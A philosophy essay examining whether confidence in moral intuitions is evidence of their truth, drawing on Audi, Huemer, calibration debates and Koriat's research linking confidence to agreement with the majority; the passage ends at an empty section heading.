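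A verdict drawn from a theory can also come to feel like an intuition. When a philosophy lecturer first met the footbridge case, she worked out from utilitarianism that one ought to push. After twenty years of teaching the case, the answer comes to her at once and feels obvious, and she is not aware of relying on any premise. To find out whether she is, we would have to know whether she would keep the verdict if she gave up utilitarianism. If she would drop it, the verdict still depends on the theory, and Audi's pre-theoretical requirement excludes it. If she would keep it, the verdict no longer depends on the theory and meets the requirement, even though she has it only through rehearsal. She could then cite it as independent evidence for utilitarianism, which seems far too easy. She might be equally firm either way.

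In the seventeenth century, René Descartes wrote that his mind could not help assenting to things as long as he perceived them clearly, and he spoke of a "great light" in the intellect. Thomas Hobbes objected that anyone free from doubt claims to have this light, and is just as disposed to affirm their opinion as someone who really knows. The light could therefore explain why a person "obstinately defends or holds on to a given opinion".

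Nie (2024) develops the objection in *The dark side of clarity*. When something seems clearly true to someone, that experience can give them some justification for believing it. It can also simply cause the belief, and may keep doing so despite strong evidence against it. In one of Nie's examples, from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a man knows that Jones is an artful deceiver, but Jones still seems to him to be a loyal friend, and he goes on believing it. In another, a patient with a paranoid delusion finds it extraordinarily clear that people are out to get her. Nie distinguishes this clarity from confidence, since either can occur without the other.

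Suppose a man missed his mother's death because a nurse told him there was no danger and he went home to sleep. It is perfectly clear to him that he wronged her. He accepts that he could not have known, and he would tell a friend in the same position that they had done nothing wrong, but he still believes it. The belief does not rest on a theory, and he understands very well what it is to wrong someone. It may even have begun as a reasonable response to the thought that she died alone. The belief seems to meet Audi's requirements, since he allows that an intuition can meet them and still be defeated by later considerations. His test for firmness requires that only something weighty should dislodge an intuition, so a belief that survives even weighty considerations still passes. Reading "moderately firm" as setting an upper limit as well as a lower one would exclude the son's belief, but then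 greater firmness would count against a belief beyond a certain point.

### Phenomenal conservatism and the strength of seemings

Those who drop the firmness requirement still have to explain why intuitions deserve any weight. Huemer relies on a principle he calls *phenomenal conservatism*, which allows people to take things to be as they appear unless something counts against doing so. Bedke states it more exactly, and in slightly different words it runs:

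> For every proposition *p*, if it seems to someone that *p*, and they believe *p* on that basis, then their belief is pro tanto and defeasibly justified.

"Pro tanto" means that the belief has some justification, which may not be enough overall. "Defeasibly" means that the person can lose this justification, for instance by learning that their impression was unreliable. The principle covers sight and memory as well as moral intuition, and it applies even if the seemings are unreliable. Bedke notes that even the victims of a demon who made everything seem other than it is would be justified in believing what seemed true to them. Huemer's main defence is that rejecting the principle is self-defeating, because anyone who argues against it must start from premises that seem true to them.

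As stated, the principle gives every seeming some weight but leaves open whether stronger ones have more. Huemer thinks it natural for anyone who accepts the principle to add that "the more obvious something seems, the stronger is its prima facie justification". In his example, one can divert a trolley from five people into a pile of sand, and everyone says that one should. He thinks this belief is better justified than the verdicts about the doctor or the ordinary switch because it is clearer and more certain.

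Huemer also uses the idea against nihilists, who hold that nothing is good or bad. They argue that good and bad, if they existed, would have to motivate every rational being, and that since nothing could do this, neither exists. Huemer starts instead from the premise that enjoyment is better than excruciating pain, and concludes that good and bad exist and that one of the nihilists' premises must be false. Both arguments are logically valid, so he decides between them by asking which premises are more obvious. The premise that enjoyment is better than excruciating pain seems far more obvious to him than the premise that nothing could motivate every rational being.

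The degree of firmness therefore still matters, even though an intuition no longer has to be firm. Huemer writes that "very clear and firm intuitions" should take precedence over weak or wavering ones. Since he thinks intuitions are seemings, "firm" here describes how something appears to a person, whereas in Audi it describes whether they have made up their mind. The utilitarian has settled on the view that the push was not wrong. If he came to believe that it was wrong because it strongly seemed so, Huemer's view would give his new belief a good deal of initial justification.

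The man from the segregated town can now claim some justification too. If mixed marriages strike him as wrong, rather than merely conflicting with his other beliefs, phenomenal conservatism gives his belief some initial support, and more support the more strongly they strike him as wrong. Huemer accepts consequences of this kind. He says that someone who had an experience of a red sky would be initially justified in thinking the sky was red. Other people's reports could then defeat that justification. He also gives less credit to intuitions that many people reject, that have complicated contents or that are open to bias. Bedke reports that in later work Huemer distrusts intuitions that come from culture, self-interest or strong emotion, and puts more trust in formal ones, such as the intuition that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must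 be better than the third. So the man ought to lower his confidence when he learns where his impression came from. Until then, on this view, he is justified to some extent, which critics may well find too generous.

Stratton-Lake also thinks that intuitions are seemings, but he doubts that every seeming justifies belief. He imagines a brain implant that makes a proposition seem true to him without improving his understanding of it, and he thinks he would be no more justified in believing it. Presumably he would still be no more justified if the implant made the proposition seem completely obvious. If so, the strength of a seeming adds justification only when it comes from a suitable source, such as a better understanding of the proposition.

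Huemer's own treatment of the Müller-Lyer illusion supports the same conclusion. He says that people believe the ruler because the accuracy of measuring seems clearer to them than the accuracy of judging by eye. One line still looks longer, however, and he suggests that people may trust the ruler because of background beliefs about which procedure is more reliable. He adds that those beliefs rest on further appearances. Even so, people ask which impression to trust rather than simply accepting the more vivid one. The strength of a moral impression is a poor reason to trust it if that strength partly reflects how easily the mind processes a proposition. A slogan that someone heard every day as a child could then seem more obvious to them than a moral truth they first heard at forty.

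## What confidence would have to do to be evidence of moral truth

Huemer gives more weight to clearer intuitions, and by 1971 Rawls was leaving out hesitant judgments because he thought them more likely to be mistaken. Both need something like this argument:

1. Some moral judgments are true.
2. People are more often confident of a moral judgment when it is true than when it is false.
3. So a confident moral judgment is more likely to be true than a hesitant one.

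Premise 2 compares two rates, so it can be true even if many people are confidently wrong. The example of the man from the segregated town doesn't refute it on its own. The premise is false only if confidence is at least as common among people who are wrong as among people who are right.

### Who would reject the argument

The philosopher Singh divides moral realism into three claims: that moral judgments can be true or false, that some of them are true, and that their truth doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Premise 1 requires only the first two.

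Non-cognitivists deny that moral judgments can be accurate or inaccurate. *As You Were* (2018) describes views of this sort, on which someone who calls the push wrong is giving a command, declaring an allegiance or expressing disapproval rather than stating a fact. Asking how often such utterances are accurate would be like asking how often "Shut the door" is accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* sets out one argument for non-cognitivism, which is that moral judgments seem to motivate people by themselves, whereas judgments about matters of fact never do. A person can disapprove wholeheartedly or with misgivings, but on this view neither attitude is closer to the facts. Error theorists also reject premise 1, but they do so because they think that moral judgments make factual claims and that none of these claims is true, however confidently people hold them.

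Relativists can accept the argument, but it establishes less than most people want. If the moral truth about mixed marriages, for the man in the segregated town, is set by his town's moral code, growing up with that code makes him both confident and right. His confidence is then excellent evidence of what the code is, but not of any moral truth beyond it.

Other critics accept that there are moral truths but doubt premise 2. *Moral Skepticism* (2014) points out that people's moral views often seem to reflect private interest, cultural practice or biology more than they recognize independent facts. If the same forces also make people confident, people will be confident in false views as readily as in true ones. As Weatherson notes in *What Good are Counterexamples?* (2003), slavery seemed morally acceptable to many people for thousands of years, and they presumably felt little hesitation.

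Some uses of intuitions don't need the argument. The forum post *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* distinguishes intuitions that serve as predictors of the truth from those that express what a person finds compelling. Its example is the Pareto principle, which says that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. If a person accepts this as a starting point that needs no further support, their record as a judge of such principles hardly matters. But it does matter if they say "I'm sure, so I'm probably right", because they are then using the intuition as a predictor.

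### How much confidence could add

A detective asks how much more often a clue turns up when the suspect is guilty than when the suspect is innocent. The same comparison, which statisticians call a *likelihood ratio*, measures how strongly confidence supports a verdict:

> likelihood ratio = (share of true verdicts that people are confident of) ÷ (share of false verdicts that people are confident of)

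To update a starting probability, one writes it as odds and multiplies by the ratio.

In an invented set of 1,000 moral verdicts, 700 are true, so a verdict picked at random has a 70 per cent chance of being true. People are confident of 60 per cent of the true verdicts and 40 per cent of the false ones, which makes 420 confident true verdicts and 120 confident false ones. About 78 per cent of these 540 confident verdicts are true. Working in odds gives the same answer. The starting odds of 70 to 30, multiplied by 1.5 (60 per cent divided by 40 per cent), become 105 to 30. The table varies the rates of confidence and keeps the starting probability at 70 per cent.

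| Confident when right | Confident when wrong | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a confident verdict is true | Chance that a hesitant verdict is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | about 78% | about 61% |
| 60% | 60% | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | about 0.67 | about 61% | about 78% |

If people hold true and false verdicts with confidence at equal rates, confidence is not evidence of truth. They could easily miss this, because with 420 confident true verdicts and 180 confident false ones, they would find that their confident verdicts were usually right. But their hesitant verdicts would be right just as often. If false verdicts were held confidently more often than true ones, a sensible person would trust the hesitant verdicts more.

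Even if premise 2 is true, confidence may add very little evidence. A ratio of 1.05 satisfies the premise but raises a probability of 70 per cent only to 71. The ratio may also vary across groups of judges or kinds of questions. If careless and self-interested judges make most of the confident mistakes, confidence could be informative in the general population but add almost no evidence among judges who pass Rawls's other tests, which already exclude such people.

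### The missing answer key

To replace these invented figures with real ones, a researcher would have to sort moral verdicts into true and false and count how many in each group are held confidently, but there is no agreed list of which verdicts are true.

In an interview with Pierson and Gibert, *Sarah McGrath*, the philosopher Sarah McGrath points out that anyone can find out which of two weather apps is better by going outside, and which of two cobblers is better by looking at the shoes. But Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, disagree about a good deal in ethics, and we have to use our own moral judgment to decide which of them is more reliable. Pierson adds that someone with a terrible sense of direction can still discover who has a good one, whereas someone with poor moral judgment will pick out people who share it. If the man from the segregated town checked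 his neighbours' moral verdicts against his own, he would rate the confident segregationists as highly reliable and conclude that confidence is a very good guide.

Non-moral facts alone can't establish which moral intuitions are true. Intuitionists usually accept what Väyrynen (2008), in *Some Good and Bad News for Ethical Intuitionism*, calls the autonomy of ethics, the view that no reasonable inference leads from wholly non-ethical premises to an ethical conclusion. We can establish that pushing the man would save five people and kill one, but we need a moral premise to conclude whether pushing him is right or wrong. Väyrynen also reports an observation by Nicholas Sturgeon that makes ethics look less peculiar. Physicists can't infer anything about unobservable particles from observations alone either, because they need theoretical assumptions too.

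Scoring people only on moral questions whose answers nobody disputes, such as whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun, is a poor test of whether confidence is evidence of truth. Nobody disputes the answers largely because everybody is so sure of them, so choosing these questions assumes the link between confidence and truth that the test is meant to check. People also give hardly any wrong answers to them, which leaves too few to show how often people are confident when they are wrong.

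McGrath thinks ethics differs from weather forecasting only in degree, since people do get some feedback. Social unrest, for example, is some evidence that a society is unjust. She also suggests that if I have usually come to agree with you after we disagreed, I have reason to think you are more likely to be right about our current disagreements. One could similarly ask people how sure they used to be of moral views they have since given up. If they had mostly been unsure, premise 2 would gain a little support. But this assumes their later views are better, and confident people may simply change their minds less, whether or not they are right.

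### The calibration challenge

In 1998 the philosopher Robert Cummins argued that the problem affects philosophical intuitions in general. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his critics could fairly ask whether his telescope had produced them. The proper response was to point the telescope at something of known size and distance and check for distortions. Cummins thinks philosophers can't test intuition this way.

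According to Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, Cummins requires intuitions to be checked against answers about the same subject that don't come from intuition or any other source that needs checking. The answers also can't be limited to cases on which everyone already agrees. Only a fully worked-out theory of the subject seems able to provide them. But anyone who had such a theory could get every answer from it and wouldn't need intuitions, so Cummins calls intuitions "epistemologically useless".

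This standard is too strict. As Irikefe points out, Galileo's telescope fails it, since people learned the sizes and distances of the test objects from sources that themselves needed checking. People also had to trust the telescope beyond the objects used to test it. Irikefe cites Edouard Machery's observation that people could test it on towers but not on the moon's craters, and that Galileo's opponent Martin Horky exploited this limitation.

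Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues therefore proposed a more modest method in *Intuition & Calibration* (2012), in which one checks an instrument on part of its range and then uses an account of how it works to argue that it is accurate elsewhere. They considered starting from several kinds of intuition, including clear and forceful ones, but concluded that philosophers had no good option yet. Irikefe is more hopeful. He would start from easy everyday judgments, such as that an act was cruel, and extend the trust they deserve to philosophical cases that could easily happen in the real world, because people use the same abilities in both. He would defer to experiments on any particular case.

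Even if Irikefe is right, he has shown only that people's verdicts in such cases are generally reliable. Premise 2 also requires that their confident verdicts be right more often than their hesitant ones. Easy cases provide too few mistakes to establish this, and the link between confidence and truth could weaken or reverse as cases get harder.

### Is perception any better off?

Ernest Sosa, as Weatherson reports, replies to Cummins that nobody can calibrate perception as a whole either. An optician who tests a patient's eyesight has to see the chart, and any colleague who tested the optician's eyes had to see one too. Similarly, a man who checks his memory of a dinner against his diary has to remember what the diary looks like and that he usually writes it up the same evening. Since we trust perception and memory without independent confirmation, Sosa thinks it is unfair to demand it for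 intuition.

Rini gives a similar answer in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, responding to Jesper Ryberg's argument that mathematics and chess have standards independent of intuition (valid proofs and won games) and that moral theory usually doesn't. Rini argues that people judge the quality of one perception by how well it fits with others. Philosophers who use reflective equilibrium check moral intuitions in the same way, against one another and against principles.

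I may be unable to check all my perceptions at once, but I can use some to catch mistakes in others, and this is much easier than in ethics. Weatherson notes that sight and touch can check each other, while it is hard to see how to divide intuitions into kinds that could do the same. Irikefe objects that checking one sense against another would be like using an uncalibrated mercury thermometer to calibrate a platinum one. But if the two thermometers agree all day, that is good evidence that both are accurate. One relies on mercury expanding and the other on a change in platinum's electrical resistance, so it would be a strange coincidence if both were wrong by the same amount. Two moral intuitions that a person learned from the same parents, however, could easily both be wrong.

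People also know how to take a better look. In *How to Be Sure*, a woman called Liz thinks the object in her hand is orange until someone asks whether she would bet $20 on it. She then rests her eyes, puts on her glasses and moves to better light. People can do something similar in ethics by thinking again when they are rested or asking someone with no stake in the matter. But while we can measure light and test glasses, we have no comparable way to show that a week of reflection has improved someone's view of the footbridge case rather than entrenched it.

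Finally, the world often exposes errors of perception, as when someone misjudges a step and falls. According to the philosopher Avner Baz, someone who gives the wrong verdict on a philosopher's imaginary case risks, at worst, disagreeing with the philosophical consensus. Irikefe answers that contact with reality doesn't stop people from giving wrong answers. He cites a survey by Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks, who showed almost 700 American adults photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. Fifteen per cent of Trump voters chose the half-empty Trump photograph, compared with 3 per cent of people who hadn't voted. This shows that loyalty can change what people see, or at least what they are willing to say. But Schaffner and Luks knew which answers were wrong, so they could have calculated the likelihood ratio if they had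 also asked people how sure they were. Nobody can do that for the footbridge case, because we have no independent way to tell which verdicts are wrong.

The comparison with perception therefore gives intuitionists a fair reply to anyone who refuses to trust intuitions without independent confirmation. But that reply applies to hesitant intuitions as well as confident ones, so it gives no reason to prefer the confident ones.

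Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2023), in *Socially conscious moral intuitionism*, offer a newer version of the comparison, between the practice of perceiving and the practice of having moral intuitions. They argue that moral intuitions are trustworthy because they come from a cognitive practice, with social elements, that is in good working order. Backes, Eklund and Michaelson question this comparison. Here too, even if the practice is in good order, we would still need to know whether the people who are surest of their intuitions take part in it best.

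### Three indirect tests

Without known correct answers to moral questions, researchers can still test for things that we would expect to accompany truth. They can ask whether confident judgments agree with other people's, stay the same when the question is asked again, and are free from influences irrelevant to the answer.

Even without knowing the correct answer to a question, we can sometimes use agreement to tell whether confident people are more likely to be right about it. Suppose 70 per cent of the people who are confident about a yes-or-no question answer "yes", and so do 70 per cent of those who are hesitant. Whichever answer is correct, the two groups are right equally often, so confidence is no evidence of the truth on that question. Now suppose 80 per cent of the confident people say "yes" but only 60 per cent of the hesitant ones do. The confident people are then right more often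 if "yes" is correct (80 per cent against 60) and less often if "no" is correct (20 per cent against 40). So greater agreement among confident people supports premise 2 only if we have a reason to think that the majority is usually right.

Unstable judgments can be only so accurate, because someone who gives opposite verdicts on the same case must be wrong in one of them. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, discusses Joanna Demaree-Cotton's review of studies that presented moral cases in different ways, usually by changing their order. She estimated that a person had around an 80 per cent chance of giving the same verdict either way. At that rate, 20 people in 100 would switch, and each would be wrong under one presentation, so at least a tenth of all the answers would be wrong. The other 80 might be right both times or wrong both times, which is why Andow warns against confusing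 consistency with reliability. Confident judgments that switched very often couldn't be very accurate, but if they switch less often than hesitant ones, they could be either more accurate or more consistently mistaken.

**Insensitivity to irrelevant influences** matters for confidence as well as for verdicts. Suppose that hearing a moral claim repeatedly makes people surer of it whether or not it is true. In the invented example, this might raise the share of confident verdicts from 60 to 80 per cent among true verdicts and from 40 to 60 per cent among false ones. The likelihood ratio then falls from 1.5 to about 1.33, and a confident verdict has a 76 per cent chance of being true instead of 78. So failing this test weakens the evidence without necessarily destroying it. Passing it shows only that the influences the researchers tried made no difference, and they can vary the typeface or the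 order of the cases but not a participant's childhood. Whether an influence is irrelevant can also be a moral question. Typeface is obviously irrelevant, but people disagree about whether it should matter that the person on the track is one's brother.

Andow argues that irrelevant changes in presentation can alter the strength of an intuition even when the verdict stays the same. He imagines John and Jane, who agree that it is wrong to claim benefits without a legal right to them and that the state should help people with certain disabilities. John feels the first point strongly and the second weakly, and Jane the reverse, so they are likely to reach rather different views of a just benefits system. If this difference in strength came from the order in which they took their philosophy classes, it should not decide what either of them concludes. Andow suggests that philosophers could rely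 on the verdicts and ignore their strength, though he doubts that ignoring it would be easy.

Defenders of intuition sometimes respond to poor results by saying that surveys collect mere answers, not genuine intuitions. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, objects that people can rarely tell the two apart in their own case, so philosophers can't be sure that their own verdicts are genuine intuitions either. A defender could count only confident answers as genuine, since people can at least report their confidence, but would then have to show that those answers do better on these tests than hesitant answers from the same surveys.

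## Confidence and agreement with other people

The Israeli psychologist Asher Koriat began studying confidence in the 1970s after noticing that when people guess the meanings of foreign words, some guesses strike them as self-evidently right. People who agree that a guess is obvious often give different reasons for it. Intuitionist theories of knowledge had traditionally assumed that self-evident truths are also universally shared, and Koriat wondered whether the guesses that felt self-evident were more often correct. Unlike moral intuitions, these guesses can be checked against a dictionary.

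### Guessing at foreign words

In *Phonetic symbolism and feeling of knowing*, Koriat (1975) gave 55 English-speaking students in Jerusalem pairs of opposites in Thai, Kannada and Yoruba. A student might see *tuun* and *luk* next to "deep" and "shallow" and have to decide which meant which. After each guess, the student rated "the unexplainable feeling that you may be correct" on a scale from 1 (a wild guess) to 4 (reasonably likely to be right).

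The students got 58 per cent of the pairs right, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Some psychologists explain such results by phonetic symbolism, the idea that certain sounds suggest the same meanings to speakers of every language. More surprisingly, the students seemed to have some sense of when their guesses about Yoruba were right. They were right 53 per cent of the time when they gave the lowest confidence rating and 66 per cent when they gave the highest. They gave a rating of 3 or 4 to 52 per cent of their correct guesses and 43 per cent of their wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so a high rating was weak evidence that a guess was right.

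Koriat soon suspected another explanation, that the students were simply more confident of whichever answer was more popular. Because they had clearly favoured the right translation for 21 of the word pairs and the wrong one for only 7, this would also have made them more confident when they were right. To separate popularity from correctness, he needed more word pairs that mislead most people.

Koriat (1976), in *Another look at the relationship between phonetic symbolism and the feeling of knowing*, used earlier results to put together 85 word pairs from six languages, including many misleading ones, and gave them to 100 students. While 94 per cent guessed correctly that the Chinese *ching* means "light" and *chung* "heavy", only 18 per cent guessed that the Hindi *ranjida* means "sad" and *khush* "happy". The table shows how often students were right when they were less confident (a rating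 of 1 or 2) and more confident (3 or 4).

| Word pairs | Number of pairs | Right when less confident | Right when more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60% of students chose the right translation | 38 | 70% | 80% |
| Neither translation clearly ahead | 28 | 48% | 51% |
| At least 60% of students chose the wrong translation | 19 | 34% | 24% |

Confident guesses were more likely than other guesses to be correct on questions most students got right, but less likely on questions most got wrong. Koriat therefore revised his earlier conclusion. Students had been more confident of the answers that other students also gave, and in 1975 those answers had mostly happened to be correct.

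The same thing happens when people have real knowledge to draw on. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), Koriat asked 41 students 105 general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers, and again included many that were likely to mislead. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.47 on questions that a clear majority got right and −0.24 on questions that a clear majority got wrong. On the misleading questions, students put their chance of being right at 69 per cent on average, but they got 23 per cent right.

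The pattern holds for perceptual judgments as well as for words and facts. In Koriat's *Subjective Confidence in Perceptual Judgments* (2011), 39 students judged which of two irregular lines was longer, for 40 pairs of lines. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.32 for pairs that most students judged correctly and −0.25 for pairs that most misjudged.

The general-knowledge results give some support to the view that confidence is a sign of being right. Koriat compared 13 misleading questions with 13 ordinary ones that had similarly large majorities. On the ordinary questions, students were 15.8 percentage points more confident of the popular answer than of the unpopular one. On the misleading questions, the gap was only 4.8 points. If confidence depended on popularity alone, the two gaps should have been about equal. They probably differed because some people know the answer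 to a misleading question. Someone who grew up in Canberra is sure that it is the capital of Australia, however many people say Sydney. In the word-matching study, where nobody knew the languages, accuracy rose by about ten points with confidence on the ordinary pairs and fell by about ten on the misleading ones.

An intuitionist could say that ethics is more like the quiz than the word-matching task, because someone who understands a moral question well can be confident of an unpopular answer. Confidence could then be evidence of truth beyond what agreement provides. But even in the quiz, confidence was a bad sign on the misleading questions, because too few people understood them well enough to be confident of an unpopular answer.

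### How confidence can follow the majority

None of these participants knew what the others had answered. To explain how their confidence could still follow the majority, Koriat, in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012), proposes that a person who has to choose between two answers does roughly the following:

1. They bring to mind a small sample of considerations from a larger pool. These can be facts and arguments, but also associations, images and hunches that they could not put into words. People with similar experience share much the same pool.
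2. They treat each consideration as a vote for one answer and choose the answer with more votes.
3. They are more confident the larger the majority of votes in their sample.

A person who is asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia may think of the Opera House, the Olympics and the harbour, and perhaps of a news report from the parliament in Canberra. Koriat thinks people base their confidence on signs such as how much conflict they felt and how long they took to decide, which are cruder than a count of the thoughts favouring each answer. These signs usually reflect how one-sided those thoughts were.

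Suppose that 75 per cent of the considerations in the pool favour Sydney and that each person draws seven at random. The chance that all seven favour Sydney is 0.75⁷, or about 0.1335. The chance that exactly six do is 7 × 0.75⁶ × 0.25, or about 0.3115. So the chance of a lopsided sample, with six or seven considerations favouring Sydney, is about 0.445. The same calculation for Canberra gives about 0.001.

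If 1,000 people answer, about 929 will say Sydney, and 445 of those will have a lopsided sample. About 71 will say Canberra, but only one of them will have a lopsided sample. The others will have reached that answer by 4 votes to 3 or 5 to 2. People who give the minority answer are therefore much less confident as a group, because their samples are more evenly split. Shyness and social pressure don't explain the difference, since these people may believe that everyone agrees with them, and neither does being wrong, since Canberra is the correct answer.

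Koriat concludes that confidence reflects reliability rather than validity. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable, because it gives the same result every time, but it isn't valid. People who say they are 80 per cent sure mean that they have an 80 per cent chance of being right. On Koriat's account, their confidence actually reflects how likely they would be to reach the same answer with a fresh sample of considerations. Other people draw on a similar pool of considerations, so confidence also roughly indicates how many of them would agree.

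In a study by Koriat, people's confidence was a better estimate of how many others agreed with them than of how often they were right. The study used 36 quiz questions and 36 line comparisons for which the majorities were of similar size. Average confidence exceeded the share of correct answers by 12.4 percentage points for the quiz and 15.9 for the lines, but it exceeded the share of other participants who gave the same answer by only 6.8 and 4.6 points.

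The model is simplified. People don't draw exactly seven considerations or weight them all equally, and someone who has thought about the footbridge case for a month isn't relying on whatever came to mind first. Koriat and Adiv (2012), in *Confidence in one's social beliefs*, call their own version an oversimplification. The model still predicts that people who give the majority answer to a question will be more confident than people who give the minority answer, whether or not the question has a correct answer that anyone can look up.

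### Beliefs, attitudes and everyday dilemmas

Koriat and Adiv tested the prediction on social beliefs. They asked 41 Israeli students whether 60 statements were true or false, including "There is a supreme being controlling the universe" and "Old people are a heavy burden on society". They told the students that there were no right or wrong answers and asked how sure they were of each answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Confidence averaged 78.9 among those who gave the majority answer and 68.7 among those who gave the minority answer. The larger the majority, the more confident its members were and the less confident the dissenters were.

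The gap remained after Koriat and Adiv adjusted for each student's usual level of confidence, so it wasn't because people who hold popular beliefs are more confident about everything. It also remained when they used an earlier Israeli survey to decide which answers counted as popular. In another of their studies, which Koriat describes, people said whether they were for or against things like capital punishment, and those who took the more common side were again surer of their attitude.

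Capital punishment is a moral issue, at least for most people who argue about it, but many of the 60 statements do not concern moral issues. The best evidence on moral judgments comes from Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. They collected 54,827 verdicts on 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. In one dilemma, a person had not told their partner that they were a millionaire. The researchers used a language model to classify how certain each commenter sounded.

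When the minority made up less than about 30 per cent of commenters, the majority usually sounded more certain. When opinion was more evenly divided, either side could sound more certain. This roughly fits Koriat's model, because a nearly even split suggests a nearly even pool of considerations, which gives neither side much of an advantage. But the evidence is weaker than that from his experiments. Only 30 of the 135 dilemmas had such small minorities, and people on Reddit can read other comments before writing their own, so some may have sounded certain because they could see that others agreed.

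Chen and colleagues then tested how people respond when they learn about agreement directly. Each of 2,159 participants read two dilemmas, gave a verdict on each and said how confident they were. Some then saw how the Reddit verdicts were divided, some saw how many people on each side were certain, some saw both, and the rest saw neither. Everyone then answered again without having seen any arguments.

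Among participants who saw nothing about other people's views, 5.3 per cent of judgments weakened, meaning that the person changed their verdict or became less confident. Seeing how the verdicts were divided tripled this to 15.9 per cent. Most of the change came from people who learned they were in the minority, whose judgments weakened 27.3 per cent of the time, compared with 7.9 per cent for people in the majority. Seeing the division also made some people more confident. Where confidence had room to rise, it rose in 25.9 per cent of cases after people saw the division, compared with 8.6 per cent when they saw nothing.

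People who draw on the same considerations tend to be confident of the same answers, even when they don't know that they agree. Finding out that they agree may make them more confident still. Sidgwick would have had more sympathy for the participants who lost confidence when they learned they were in the minority than for those who gained it when they learned that others agreed with them.

Other people's certainty also had an effect. When participants saw only how certain each side was, 18.5 per cent of judgments weakened if the participant's own side was less certain and 5.3 per cent if it was not. When participants saw both kinds of information, the effect depended on whether they were in the majority or the minority. In the majority, 11.7 per cent of judgments weakened when the participant's own side was less certain and 4.0 per cent when it was not. In the minority, the figures were 20.3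 and 18.1 per cent, too close to count as a real difference.

Treating other people's certainty as extra evidence is risky. Suppose a woman thinks the secret millionaire behaved badly and learns that 80 per cent of commenters agree, most of them with no doubt at all. If they are certain because they thought of the same things she did, their certainty adds little to their agreement, and she will be counting the same considerations twice. Chen and colleagues say they have not shown that anyone's revised judgment was better. They point out that confident allies could help a minority keep a correct view or protect a mistaken one from correction.

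### Nagel's comparison with illusions

The philosopher Jennifer Nagel accepts Koriat's findings and thinks they don't undermine intuitions. Her paper *Intuitions and Experiments* (2011) is about intuitions concerning knowledge. In one of its examples, Wanda glances at a station clock that says 4:15. The clock stopped two days ago, but it happens to be 4:15 when she looks. Wanda has a true belief and good reason to hold it, yet most people say that she doesn't know what time it is. In 1963, Edmund Gettier used cases like this to attack the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. He offered no theory of his own and had no proof of his verdicts, but he was sure of them, and his readers shared them even though many had accepted the theory.

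Nagel uses Koriat's model to explain Gettier's success. Other people will probably share a strong intuition, just as they would probably get the same result if they repeated a good experiment. Nagel says Jennifer Wright's studies of how sure people are about cases like Gettier's also fit the model. But she admits that the model explains only why strong intuitions are persuasive, since philosophers could all confidently share an illusion.

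Nagel replies that the same is true of eyesight. In one of Koriat's pairs of lines, about 85 per cent of people picked the shorter line as the longer one, and they could not tell by introspection that this pair was different from the others. We still trust our eyes. Shared illusions are rare in ordinary life, so the visual judgments people are most confident of are still right more often than the ones they hesitate over. Nagel then argues that intuitions about knowledge come from what psychologists call mindreading, the everyday ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. This ability is also generally reliable, because people use it to predict what others will do and can learn when their predictions fail.

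She supports the claim that everyone uses the same ability with a study of 222 undergraduates from many ethnic backgrounds. They said the person in the story had knowledge in 72 per cent of ordinary cases and 33 per cent of Gettier cases. Neither ethnicity nor gender made a significant difference. This is evidence that people share a pool of intuitions, but the claim that those intuitions are mostly true has to rest on the argument about prediction and correction.

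Koriat's model can show how much the accuracy of confident people depends on illusions being rare. We again assume that 75 per cent of the pool favours one answer to every question, and we call people confident if at least six of their seven considerations agree. The table shows how often confident people would be right when the pool favours the truth on different shares of the questions.

| Questions on which the pool favours the truth | Confident answers that are right | Hesitant answers that are right |
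|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 70% | 70% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 35% |

Confident answers are right almost exactly as often as majority answers are, so it makes sense to prefer them when judging the lengths of lines, where the majority may well be right nine times in ten. Nagel's defence would apply to ethics only if most people's moral considerations point towards the truth on most of the questions that matter.

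### Whether shared moral illusions are rare

There is some reason for optimism, because much everyday moral judgment depends on mindreading. To see that a joke was cruel, a person has to see that it hurt someone and that the joker knew it would. People get corrected about such things, as when a man who thinks his teasing is harmless sees his sister leave the room in tears. Nagel's argument gives people reason to trust their strong impressions about who is hurt and who meant it, and many moral verdicts follow easily from those impressions.

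Feedback is much less helpful for learning whose pain matters and how much. If I wrongly believe that a colleague knows the meeting has moved, she goes to the wrong room and I learn that I was wrong. If I wrongly believe that I may break a promise to her, she may be angry, but her anger shows me what she thinks about promises, and she could be wrong too. Most of the correction people receive on moral questions is praise for agreeing with others and blame for disagreeing. This trains people to agree with their neighbours, whether or not their neighbours are right, and could easily produce a pool of considerations that is widely shared and badly mistaken.

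A defender of Nagel's approach could reply that most moral judgments are about simple matters, such as whether to return a borrowed book, and that people get nearly all of these right. This seems true to me, as it will to most readers, though we have no independent way to check it. But it helps less than it appears to, because people can be right about most moral questions and still often be wrong about a particular kind. A traveller who generally judges distances well should still distrust a confident impression in fog. The moral mistakes of whole societies, such as accepting slavery, were concentrated in the treatment of people whom the majority didn't regard as equals. In these cases, the majority could also ignore the people best placed to correct the mistake.

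People can't check a moral impression by measuring it, but they can look for considerations they have missed by asking those affected or reading what people from other countries have written.

### A town that agrees on a mistake

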